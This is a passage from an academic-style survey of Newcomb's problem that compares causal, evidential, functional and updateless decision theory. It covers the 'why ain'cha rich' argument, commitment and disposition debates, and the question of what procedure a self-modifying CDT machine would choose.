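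In 1999 James Joyce defended the same reply with a version of the problem quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He tells you that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. It is hard to see what refusing would now achieve.

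The first of the reply's two claims is the weaker one. Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such, since it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whether or not they are rational. He thinks causal decision theorists should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off here. Yudkowsky and Soares add that one can invent a problem to favour any theory, even "alphabetical decision theory", on which one picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. We can dismiss that theory's success because it does badly almost everywhere else. But to dismiss one-boxers' success in the same way, we would already have to know that one-boxing is irrational.

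The second claim, which two-boxers can make without calling anyone irrational, is that one-boxers had better options. A one-boxer who finds the million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who finds an empty box was choosing between nothing and $1,000.

Lewis didn't expect the reply to convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded that they couldn't. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million only when it expects the act that EDT counts as irrational. If x is the agent's probability that the million is there if it takes one box, and y is the same probability if it takes both, then EDT favours one-boxing when x is greater than y + 0.001.

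- If x is greater than y + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor therefore rewards two-boxing, which makes x close to 0 and y close to 1.
- If x is less than y + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational. The predictor therefore rewards one-boxing, which makes x close to 1 and y close to 0.
- If x equals y + 0.001, neither act is irrational. The predictor never leaves the million, so x and y are both close to 0.

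Each case contradicts itself, so no predictor could carry out this policy. Under EDT, expecting an act to go with a large enough reward makes the act rational. The result is what Lewis called a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently reject the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality and two-boxers can consistently keep believing it.

### Two dissenters

Wolfgang Spohn used to give the two-boxers' reply himself. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he reports that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT. Later, the reply began to sound "self-pitying" and "just wrong" to him. He came to think that a conception of rationality must be a poor one if it leads people to complain that irrationality is rewarded.

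That reports a change of mind more than it argues for one. Spohn's case for one-boxing is that CDT itself recommends it if the agent's decision causes both the act and the prediction. He compares this to an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer. A rational person in that world would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Likewise, if the predictor detects a decision that the agent has already made, the agent should decide on one box.

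Spohn's account requires the decision to exist by time 1, although the agent may not hear about the boxes until time 2. Spohn suggests that people can be committed to something they have never considered, just as they believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The account helps an agent that discovers it was a one-boxer all along, but an agent that really is undecided at time 2 has not yet made the decision that was supposed to cause the prediction.

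Arif Ahmed defends the argument without changing when the agent decides. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports that Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains, but thinks this "looks beside the point". In Ahmed's view, causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that it matters what would happen if they chose differently, and they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better. Schwarz replies that if both kinds of agent faced the same boxes, the two-boxers would always end up with $1,000 more, and that evidential decision theorists merely have an intuition that this doesn't matter.

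In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to win a million. He compares them to people in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Frankfurt cases". In a typical case, a man freely decides to do something, but a hidden observer would have stepped in at the first sign that he was going to decide otherwise. Many philosophers say the man had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also say two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million.

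The hidden observer in the Frankfurt case never acts. He removes the man's alternatives only because he would have acted if he had seen an earlier sign of a different decision. By the same standard, a two-boxer had an opportunity to win the million, because the predictor would have filled the box if he had seen earlier signs of a different decision. A two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by denying that the man lacked alternatives, as some philosophers do.

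### Ways of measuring success

"One-boxers do better" can mean several things. The table gives the standard payoffs when the predictor is 99 percent accurate.

| Measure | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff for each type of agent | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Payoff if the opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff if the opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected payoff over a life with ten such problems, all predicted after the agent acquires its procedure | $9,900,000 | $110,000 |
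| Expected payoff by the beliefs held before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing does better when we hold the contents of the box fixed, and one-boxing does better by the other measures. We can't settle the matter by counting measures, because all those that favour one-boxing allow one-boxers to find the box full more often than two-boxers do. The two sides disagree about whether to allow that.

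Schwarz says we can learn something from comparing agents' winnings only if the agents faced the same choice. Everyone who flies first class is rich, for example, but buying a first-class ticket won't make you rich. He thinks two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. Ahmed thinks they only need to have the same information. He objects that nobody can justify Schwarz's standard without assuming that two-boxing is right. Schwarz agrees, but replies that Ahmed can't justify his own standard without assuming evidential decision theory.

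The lifetime measure depends on when the predictions happen. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow points out that a predictor could make all its forecasts before the first round. An agent that then became a two-boxer would gain $1,000 in each of the ten rounds and lose nothing. The lifetime figures in the table favour one-boxing because they assume the agent's procedure was in place early enough to affect every forecast.

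Gallow's two-boxer also proposes judging people by how much their choices add to what the world has already given them, just as we wouldn't call someone a good investor for inheriting a fortune. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, one-boxers are offered an average of $901,000 across the two boxes and take $900,000 of it, while two-boxers are offered an average of $101,000 and take all of it.

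The one-boxer uses another game to show a drawback of this measure. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y, and nothing if it expects the player to take X. At 90 percent accuracy, people who take Y get $20 each time, and people who take X get $10 on average. But those who take Y leave behind an average of $90, which is $70 more than they get, while those who take X leave behind $20, which is only $10 more than they get on average. The two-boxer accepts that, by her measure, X is therefore the rational choice even though it earns half as much.

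Measuring payoffs by earlier beliefs also requires choosing how to calculate a strategy's results. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 that agents should follow the strategy that looks best by the beliefs they would have with no evidence. Greene points out that such an agent wouldn't know whether the prediction had already happened. If it calculates results as CDT does, and the predictor is nearly perfect, it should one-box only if it assigns a probability above about 0.001 to the prediction still being in the future. If it calculates them as EDT does, it will one-box, but it will also give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

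### When evidential reasoners end up poorer

The taunt also applies to evidential decision theorists, who take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, agents that follow EDT or CDT usually see an empty box and average $11,000. Agents that follow FDT leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full and take it when the second box is empty, so they average $990,010. If higher average winnings show that a choice is rational, EDT is mistaken too.

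According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee winning a million whatever she chooses, so it is unfair to compare her with someone looking at a full one. This is sensible for the transparent boxes, but the two-boxer says something very similar about the opaque box. And if we judge choices by their expected payoff given the agent's evidence, we are already using EDT.

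Followers of CDT also get richer than followers of EDT in some cases. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. An EDT agent prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if told it will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told it will lose, so it always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per bet. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents per bet. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, reply that the case is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets.

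Wells tries to meet such complaints with a case in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. The coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay, and has set a light as follows:

- on, if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay
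- off, if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay
- on or off by the toss of a coin in the other two cases

The agent may look at the light for free, or give up $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box would show that it contains the cheque, so EDT values paying at $3,000 and not paying at about $2,667. If the light is off, not paying would show that the box contains the invoice, so EDT values not paying at −$4,000 and paying at about −$3,667. An EDT agent would therefore pay $3,000 for the box whatever it saw. Since it can foresee this, it gives up $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

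Ahmed answers in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He finds four problems that the story could describe, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Weatherson (2024) says in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson replies that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one, so if such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument fails too.

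Weatherson adds a case that avoids the complaint. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon that has accurately predicted the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses heads or tails. All the theories recommend "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", while a version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "up". The EDT agent's answers reveal how the coin landed, and it averages 42 points. The other agent always says "up", which reveals nothing about the coin, and it averages 127.

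Most of that lead comes from a 400-point prize, which the agent wins if the coin lands heads, the agent says "up" and the demon guesses wrong. If the prize were less than 60, the EDT agent would do better on average. Yet the theories differ only about what to say after tails, when nobody can win that prize. So which theory makes its followers richer depends on the size of a prize that has no bearing on the disputed choice. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument. He leaves open whether FDT's defenders can, since they don't judge a choice only by what can still happen after it.

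### Success-first theories

Greene accepts that EDT's success doesn't carry over to other problems, and looks for theories whose success does, which he calls "success-first" theories. Decision theorists usually start from principles that seem self-evident and work out what these imply. Greene wants them to work more like scientists testing a drug, by finding out which ways of deciding get the best results.

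He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. According to the standard theory, neither answer is better, so they should choose at random, and they will match half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought that whatever rule works best in such a game is a rational rule, even if nobody can derive it from first principles.

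An experiment changes an independent variable and measures the effect. Greene thinks the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about whether that variable should be the agent's act or its decision theory. Changing only the act favours two-boxing in both the ordinary and the transparent problem, while changing the theory before the prediction favours one-boxing in both. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking is better either way. A success-first theory should therefore one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem, as FDT does.

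Greene thinks we should vary the theory, because it is odd to regard rationality as a handicap. Once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the agents that do best should be the rational ones. A causal decision theorist will reply that Greene hasn't removed all the bad luck, because two-boxers still face an empty box. His proposal also works only if adopting a theory can affect what is in the boxes. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, Greene says, we would be testing whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

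### Fair problems

No decision theory does best in every possible problem, since a demon could always punish agents for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A predictor that scans an agent's brain and punishes it for following CDT is unfair, but they say Newcomb's predictor is fair because it responds only to whether the agent takes one box, not to why.

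Greene similarly excludes problems in which the conditions for reward or punishment essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If someone poisoned all the patients who received a flu treatment, we wouldn't conclude that the treatment is useless.

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's winning in a class of problems is a weak argument for it when nobody has defined the class. He also thinks the claim that FDT does best in the classic cases begs the question, because CDT's defenders believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the first difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent will always lose, while others may win. They consider this unfair, but they have no general method for turning it into an equally hard problem for the other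 theories. Greene's restriction may not exclude this case either, because agents are punished only for what they do.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that even a clearer definition would not be neutral. If "depends" means "is correlated with", EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it means "would be different if the agent acted differently", a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. He has a vague idea of a third meaning on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is made to suit FDT.

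Demski's proposal to judge policies by the beliefs that define the problem is more definite. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's "construction", because this supplies the probabilities. In the transparent problem, these probabilities cover the cases in which the agent finds the second box empty, even if the problem was described as one where both boxes are full. Demski says the best policy is then well defined when there is only one player, but not when there are several or when the agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics.

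His proposal largely answers the complaint about vagueness for the problems it covers. But it evaluates the agent from a time before the boxes were filled. A causal decision theorist who sees two full boxes can ask why the cases in which she would have found less money should count against taking both.

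## What should an agent do if it would rather have run a different procedure?

A causal decision theorist can take both boxes and still admit that she would once have paid a great deal to become someone who takes only one. If the predictor examines dispositions and is 99 percent accurate, becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is worth $979,000 to her by CDT's standard. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the same change would lose her $1,000, so she should refuse it even if it were free.

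The agent has a reason to become a one-boxer only if the predictor's evidence will reflect the change. If it will, and the predictor's accuracy is q, changing before the prediction is worth 2,000,000q − 1,001,000 dollars. One of Neal's staged predictors is 77 percent accurate, for which the formula would give $539,000, but the formula doesn't apply because that predictor goes by facts such as height and schooling, which becoming a one-boxer doesn't alter. CDT values the change at minus $1,000 there, whenever it happens.

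A standard is "self-effacing" if it recommends adopting some procedure other than trying to follow that standard. CDT is self-effacing for an agent that expects a predictor to examine its disposition. CDT's recommendation to an agent with no such warning is less clear. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents it expects to take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, because the demon has forecast their choice in the original problem rather than this one. If the demon is 99 percent accurate, agents disposed to one-box in the original problem average $11,000 and those disposed to two-box average $991,000. An agent equally likely to face either case would do very slightly better as a two-boxer.

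A reader of Schwarz's post replied that vengeful demons are rare, but people constantly decide whether to trust each other based on character, much as in Newcomb's problem. That seems right about ordinary life. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, which could explain why they honor that trust without the need for a special theory of choice.

An agent may also reach time 2 without having changed its procedure, because nobody warned it or it didn't know how. It still has to choose, even though it would rather have been a one-boxer.

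### Taking both boxes anyway

One answer is that the agent's position is not puzzling. Halperin, in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, argues that whether to take one box or two depends on when the agent decides. An agent that can commit itself before the prediction should commit to one box, while one that arrives uncommitted should take both.

Halperin compares the agent to a central bank. The bank wants the public to expect low inflation. Once firms and workers have agreed wages on that expectation, the bank is tempted to raise employment with a burst of inflation. The public foresees this and expects high inflation, so the bank ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. In 1982 the economists Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter pointed out that the bank ranks its four possible outcomes just as Newcomb's agent does, with the public in the predictor's role.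 Economists handle the bank's problem with standard tools, and Halperin sees no need for new ones here. He calls looking for a decision theory that never faces such conflicts a "fool's errand", though he has no proof that one is impossible.

The comparison fits the bank, but most familiar cases of time inconsistency are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people whose preferences reverse because the way they discount the future leads them to weigh the same rewards differently as time passes. Someone might prefer $100 now to $200 in three years, yet prefer $200 in nine years to $100 in six. Dividing each sum by one plus half the years of delay produces this pattern. The smaller sum is worth $100 against $80 when it is available now, but $25 against about $36 when it is six years away.

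The agent in Newcomb's problem values money the same way before and after the prediction. Its choice can cause less after the prediction, but this affects the ranking of acts only under a theory, such as CDT, that ranks them by what they cause. An EDT agent facing an opaque box prefers one-boxing both before and after the prediction, so it has no inconsistency to manage. Halperin says he cannot see what the philosophers' theories add, but his advice for the uncommitted agent is the same as CDT's, and a one-boxer will ask for an argument for it.

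Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses an example based on Thomas Schelling's work, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats no longer work and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts is not, and it does no good because the robber was already convinced. On Parfit's view, an agent can therefore have good reason to acquire a disposition and no good reason to act on it.

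A two-boxer can say the same about one-boxing. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* holds that a two-boxer may envy the one-boxer's disposition without envying her choice. The two-boxer would do best to have that disposition when the predictor examines her and then take both boxes.

### Acting on a disposition worth having

David Gauthier held that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational, and he wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements. People who always pursue their own interests make poor partners, because others can usually tell that they will cheat. Gauthier therefore recommended "constrained maximisation", which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise pursuing one's own interests. Darwall (2022) summarises his argument as moving from the claim that agents should accept this theory to the claim that it is correct.

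Parfit tests the view on a desert island where two people can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and makes threats to get his way. The other turns himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting the threats to stop. Then the bomber has a lapse and announces that he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit distinguishes three versions of what Gauthier might say. It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent

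- (A) acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make the agent's life go better
- (B) still has reason to believe that acquiring it made the agent's life go better
- (C) has reason to believe that having it is making the agent's life go better now

| Situation | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disposition to ignore threats has never helped | ignore the threat and die | hand over the coconut | hand over the coconut |
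| The same disposition once saved the man's life | ignore the threat and die | ignore the threat and die | hand over the coconut |
| A trustworthy person could secretly break a promise and gain | keep it | keep it | break it |
| A one-boxer faces boxes that the predictor has filled | one-box | one-box | two-box |

Gauthier began with version A and moved to B to avoid the result in the first row. Parfit replies with the case in the second row, and adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he gave up the coconut. Only version C avoids his pointless death, but it also permits the secret betrayal that Gauthier wanted to rule out. Version C doesn't support one-boxing either, because by time 2 the disposition has already brought any benefit it will bring.

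Parfit also attacks the step that Darwall describes, in which Gauthier starts from the ordinary theory that a rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, and uses it to argue that agents would do better to believe his own theory instead. Shelly Kagan objected that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation gives no support to Gauthier's. Parfit adds that a belief can be useful without being true, as it would be if a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

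In a separate argument about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claims that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy's success requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. This answer fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the reward there depends on a forecast of the act itself. If the predictor is perfect, nobody gets the million without also leaving the $1,000. Parfit could still point out that leaving the $1,000 doesn't cause the million to be there, which is what the two sides were already disputing.

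Gauthier's view offers little guidance to an agent that never changed its disposition. He can criticise its two-boxing because it expresses an inferior disposition. But the agent has no one-boxing disposition to act on, and learning what was wrong with its disposition at time 0 doesn't settle how it should choose at time 2.

### Commitments the agent never made

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute" choosers, who make a plan and stick to it because they resolved to. They do well when they know in advance that they will face a predictor. If they first hear of the prediction after it has been made, they have made no resolution and take both boxes. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) describes a case in which such an unwarned agent faces open boxes. She argues that anyone who revises the theory of rationality so that rational agents succeed will need a more radical revision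 than the debate had suggested.

Defenders of UDT hold that an agent should act as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, even if it never thought of making one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) illustrates this with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict a wealthy AI system's behavior has built a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the system would then pay her $100 million to disable it. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses nothing, because the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus.

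Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing among policies is never a disadvantage, because one possible policy is to respond to each observation as CDT would. An agent that picks policies can therefore always copy an agent that picks acts, while the reverse isn't true. This is correct if we score agents before they observe anything, but it doesn't show why an agent already looking at the virus should care about that score.

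It also matters how far back the agent looks. Suppose a generous predictor examined the agent on Monday and paid it a billion dollars if it expected the agent to take both boxes. On Friday, the usual predictor filled the boxes. Both predictors are 90 percent reliable, and the agent hears about all this on Saturday. On Wednesday it would have wanted to commit to one-boxing, but on the previous Sunday it would have wanted to commit to two-boxing. The agent therefore can't follow a rule of honouring every commitment an earlier self would have wanted. UDT avoids this contradiction by choosing from the standpoint of the agent's beliefs before any observation, and like CDT and EDT, it recommends taking both boxes.

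Schmied wants this practical advice without the claim about rationality. In his July 2026 essay, he invites readers to make a "great commitment" on the spot to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the essay, thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't produce the rational act, contrary to what people expect. Schmied disagreed, replying that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the seemingly irrational act is the correct one, and he accepts that claim.

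The objection that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too early is strongest for the agent that never committed. If keeping faith with a past self isn't part of rationality, an agent that wants only money has no reason to do it. Schmied has suggested that rationality might have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments. But the two parts would then recommend different acts at time 2, and the agent would need a way to choose between them.

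### Deciding to be committed

Schmied thinks making the commitment might be as easy as flipping a switch. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a reason to doubt this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects this intention, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

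You would happily drink the toxin and be ill for a day if drinking it earned you a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and you will have no reason to drink. Since you can see this now, you expect not to drink, and so you don't intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. The contract rules out hypnosis and side arrangements such as hiring someone to kill you if you back out.

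Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will. What we can intend depends on our reasons for acting, just as what we can believe depends on our evidence. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* also argues that ordinary agents can't win the prize, and names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Spohn also dissents, defending drinking the toxin with the same revised form of CDT that he uses to defend one-boxing.

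If Kavka is right, believing CDT has a practical disadvantage. Someone who thinks two-boxing will be rational at time 2 will struggle to intend to one-box, however much she wants to, while someone who thinks one-boxing is rational can simply intend it. That is a reason to want to believe FDT or Gauthier's theory, but it isn't evidence that either is true, as Parfit's demon illustrates. People also find it hard to adopt a belief just because it would be useful.

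Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, is more hopeful about what rational agents can do. She defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. Some philosophers defend it by arguing that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others argue that it is rational to follow a way of deliberating that is beneficial as a whole. If either defence works, a rational agent can just resolve to do something and do it, and does not need penalties or other precommitment devices.

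Andreou also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging procedures. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond it, so we can assess it either as a whole or bit by bit. She suggests that if we assess acts and procedures in the same way, our verdicts won't conflict. A one-boxer could apply this to the period from time 0 to time 2 and treat the final choice as the end of one long act. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue along these lines, comparing a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone.

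The golf comparison supports two-boxing nearly as well as one-boxing. A golfer who plans to stop her arms at impact will probably hit the ball badly, which is why coaches teach the follow-through. But if she could stop them after a good strike, the ball would fly just as far. The comparison also doesn't fit an agent that first hears of the boxes at time 2, because that agent has no earlier plan to follow through on.

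The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh put another difficulty with resolve to Gauthier as a dilemma. If the agent can still revoke its disposition at time 2, it has every reason to, and if it can't, acting on the disposition isn't voluntary. Some of Schmied's readers thought they would revoke theirs. One would pay a few hundred dollars to honour what a past self would have wanted, but would not burn to death for it. Schmied reassures them that the commitment is vague, so if it turns out to require something crazy, they can decide they never meant that. But an accurate predictor would foresee this, so the commitment would be least useful in high-stakes cases.

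### The procedure CDT would choose

A machine that can rewrite its own code may not have Kavka's difficulty, because it can replace whatever would have made it change its mind. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a machine following CDT would turn itself into if it were about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

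If the machine can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and the machine will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance comes after the copying, CDT recommends no change, even though the machine's goals and the game are the same. The machine now treats the copy's choice as unaffected by anything it does. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

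The successor that CDT recommends, known as "son-of-CDT", therefore depends on when the machine switches. It does whatever would have been best to commit to at that moment, given what the machine could still cause. Suppose the machine switches on Tuesday and later meets two of Newcomb's predictors. If the predictor scanned it on Wednesday, the successor takes one box, because the switch influenced the scan. If the predictor scanned it on Monday and worked out from the scan what it would later become, the successor takes both boxes. Its choices can differ in this way even when the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are identical in the two cases.

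Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case uses this gap. It is the earlier blackmail case, except that the researcher has the machine's original source code, and the machine can rewrite itself after she obtains the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. She will work out whether machines with this code would rewrite themselves to refuse, and if they would, she will leave the machine alone.

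Under CDT, the machine doesn't use it. The researcher's conclusion depends on the original code, so nothing the machine does now can affect her conclusion. Let r be the machine's credence that she will conclude that it would pay. If she releases the virus, a machine that has made itself refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. If she doesn't, the change makes no difference, so the change is worth −50r million dollars, which is never positive. A machine that is certain she will release the virus would give up $49 million to avoid the change and then pay the $100 million as well, whereas a machine that could be relied on to make itself refuse would have lost nothing.

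The machine can't avoid the loss by using CDT to rewrite itself earlier, even before the researcher has seen the code. She reasons about the original code, and under CDT the machine treats the behaviour of any other instance of that code as independent of its own, so CDT doesn't lead it to a procedure that avoids the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to Schmied's great commitment, and added that the successor, son-of-CDT, loses every race to commit first. Presumably the successor treats the terms as already fixed by any opponent that committed before the switch.

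Schmied replies that the gap hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their uncommitted selves precisely enough to exploit it. This seems fair, but code is easier to copy and study than a brain. For machines, a causal decision theorist can also reply that the machine might be the researcher's model of it. Suppose the machine has credence s that it is the model, and wants the real machine to keep its money. Making itself refuse saves at least $100 million if it is the model, by preventing the blackmail, and costs at most $50 million if it is real. CDT therefore recommends the change if s exceeds one third. But the researcher may be able to predict the machine by analysing its code, without running a model that could wonder whether it was real.

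### Two principles in conflict

No theory satisfies both of the principles behind these disputes in every case. The first is that it isn't rational to do what you know will make things worse for you. The second is that a correct theory of rational choice shouldn't recommend abandoning itself. CDT satisfies the first at time 2 but violates the second at time 0. UDT does better on the second, but it violates the first whenever it recommends leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see.

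The first principle is hard to deny in the transparent problem, where the agent can see that leaving the $1,000 gains it nothing. In MacAskill's Bomb case, violating the principle is fatal, because FDT recommends taking a box with a visible bomb inside. Defenders of UDT answer that such cases almost never arise for agents that follow their advice, so accepting a rare loss brings a much larger expected gain. They also point out that in a world with predictors, an agent with a fixed policy of never making things worse ends up worse off. A causal decision theorist can accept both points, since they concern the value of having a policy and not the value of the act.

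Arif Ahmed attacks the first principle from another direction. According to Schwarz's discussion in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates the second version. It is possible to build such a case from the standard boxes. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must make one of two bets:

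- a bet that the predictor was right, which wins $1,000 or loses $4,000
- a bet that the predictor was wrong, which wins $3,000 or loses $1,000

If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, a CDT agent will bet that the predictor was right, whichever boxes the agent took. If it starts out thinking that the opaque box is probably empty, it will also take both boxes, even if it foresees the bet. These two choices leave it with $2,000 if the opaque box is empty and $997,000 if it is full. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong would have left it with $3,000 or $999,000. The agent would have been better off in either case, and it could have worked this out in advance.

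Ahmed goes too far in concluding that the principle for single acts is "completely unmotivated". An agent at time 2 controls what it does now and may not control how it will bet later, so it is reasonable to hold single acts to a standard that sequences don't always meet. But if the agent could bind itself to a whole sequence at the start, CDT would recommend doing so, which would make the theory self-effacing again.

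The second principle appeals to people who expect a theory of rational choice to be something an agent can live by. It also challenges anyone who takes CDT's advice to switch to explain why they don't adopt UDT, which gives the same advice without making it depend on an arbitrary date. The successor procedure has already given up the feature that made CDT attractive, since it leaves $1,000 in plain view whenever the predictor examined the agent after the switch. A causal decision theorist can reply that she was asked which acts are rational, and that the inelegance of a useful procedure doesn't affect the answer.

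Moral philosophers mostly agree with her on the general point, since few of them reject utilitarianism for being self-effacing. Kagan's dilemma also limits what self-effacement can prove. If CDT is false, it doesn't matter what CDT recommends adopting, and if it is true, the recommendation can't refute it. If the principle has no exceptions, demons that punish a theory's followers would rule out every theory, including UDT. The principle's defenders therefore need a definition of a fair problem, which nobody has yet supplied.

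## Should an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm?

FDT's defenders rely partly on the principle that a correct theory shouldn't recommend abandoning itself, but they also think CDT goes wrong at time 2, when the agent imagines the acts it could perform. An agent using CDT imagines changing only its act and the act's effects, whereas an agent using FDT imagines changing the output of its decision function, and with it any accurate forecast of that output.

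### Three surgeries on one problem

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to use these graphs to calculate what would have happened if something had been different. Anna Salamon explains the method in *Decision theory* (2009) with a graph of attendance at a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out how many would have come if last Wednesday had been sunny, we set the "sunny" node to "yes", ignore the arrow from the season, leave the day as Wednesday and recalculate the number of people.

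This step is called "surgery" because it cuts the arrows into the chosen node. Surgery that sets Wednesday to sunny leaves the probability of summer unchanged, whereas learning that Wednesday was sunny would raise it.

Salamon works through Newcomb's problem three times, cutting the causal graph in a different place each time. In the first analysis, the agent cuts at its own act. No arrow leads from the act at time 2 to the forecast at time 1, so setting the act leaves the probability of a full box unchanged. This is CDT's method, and it leads to two-boxing.

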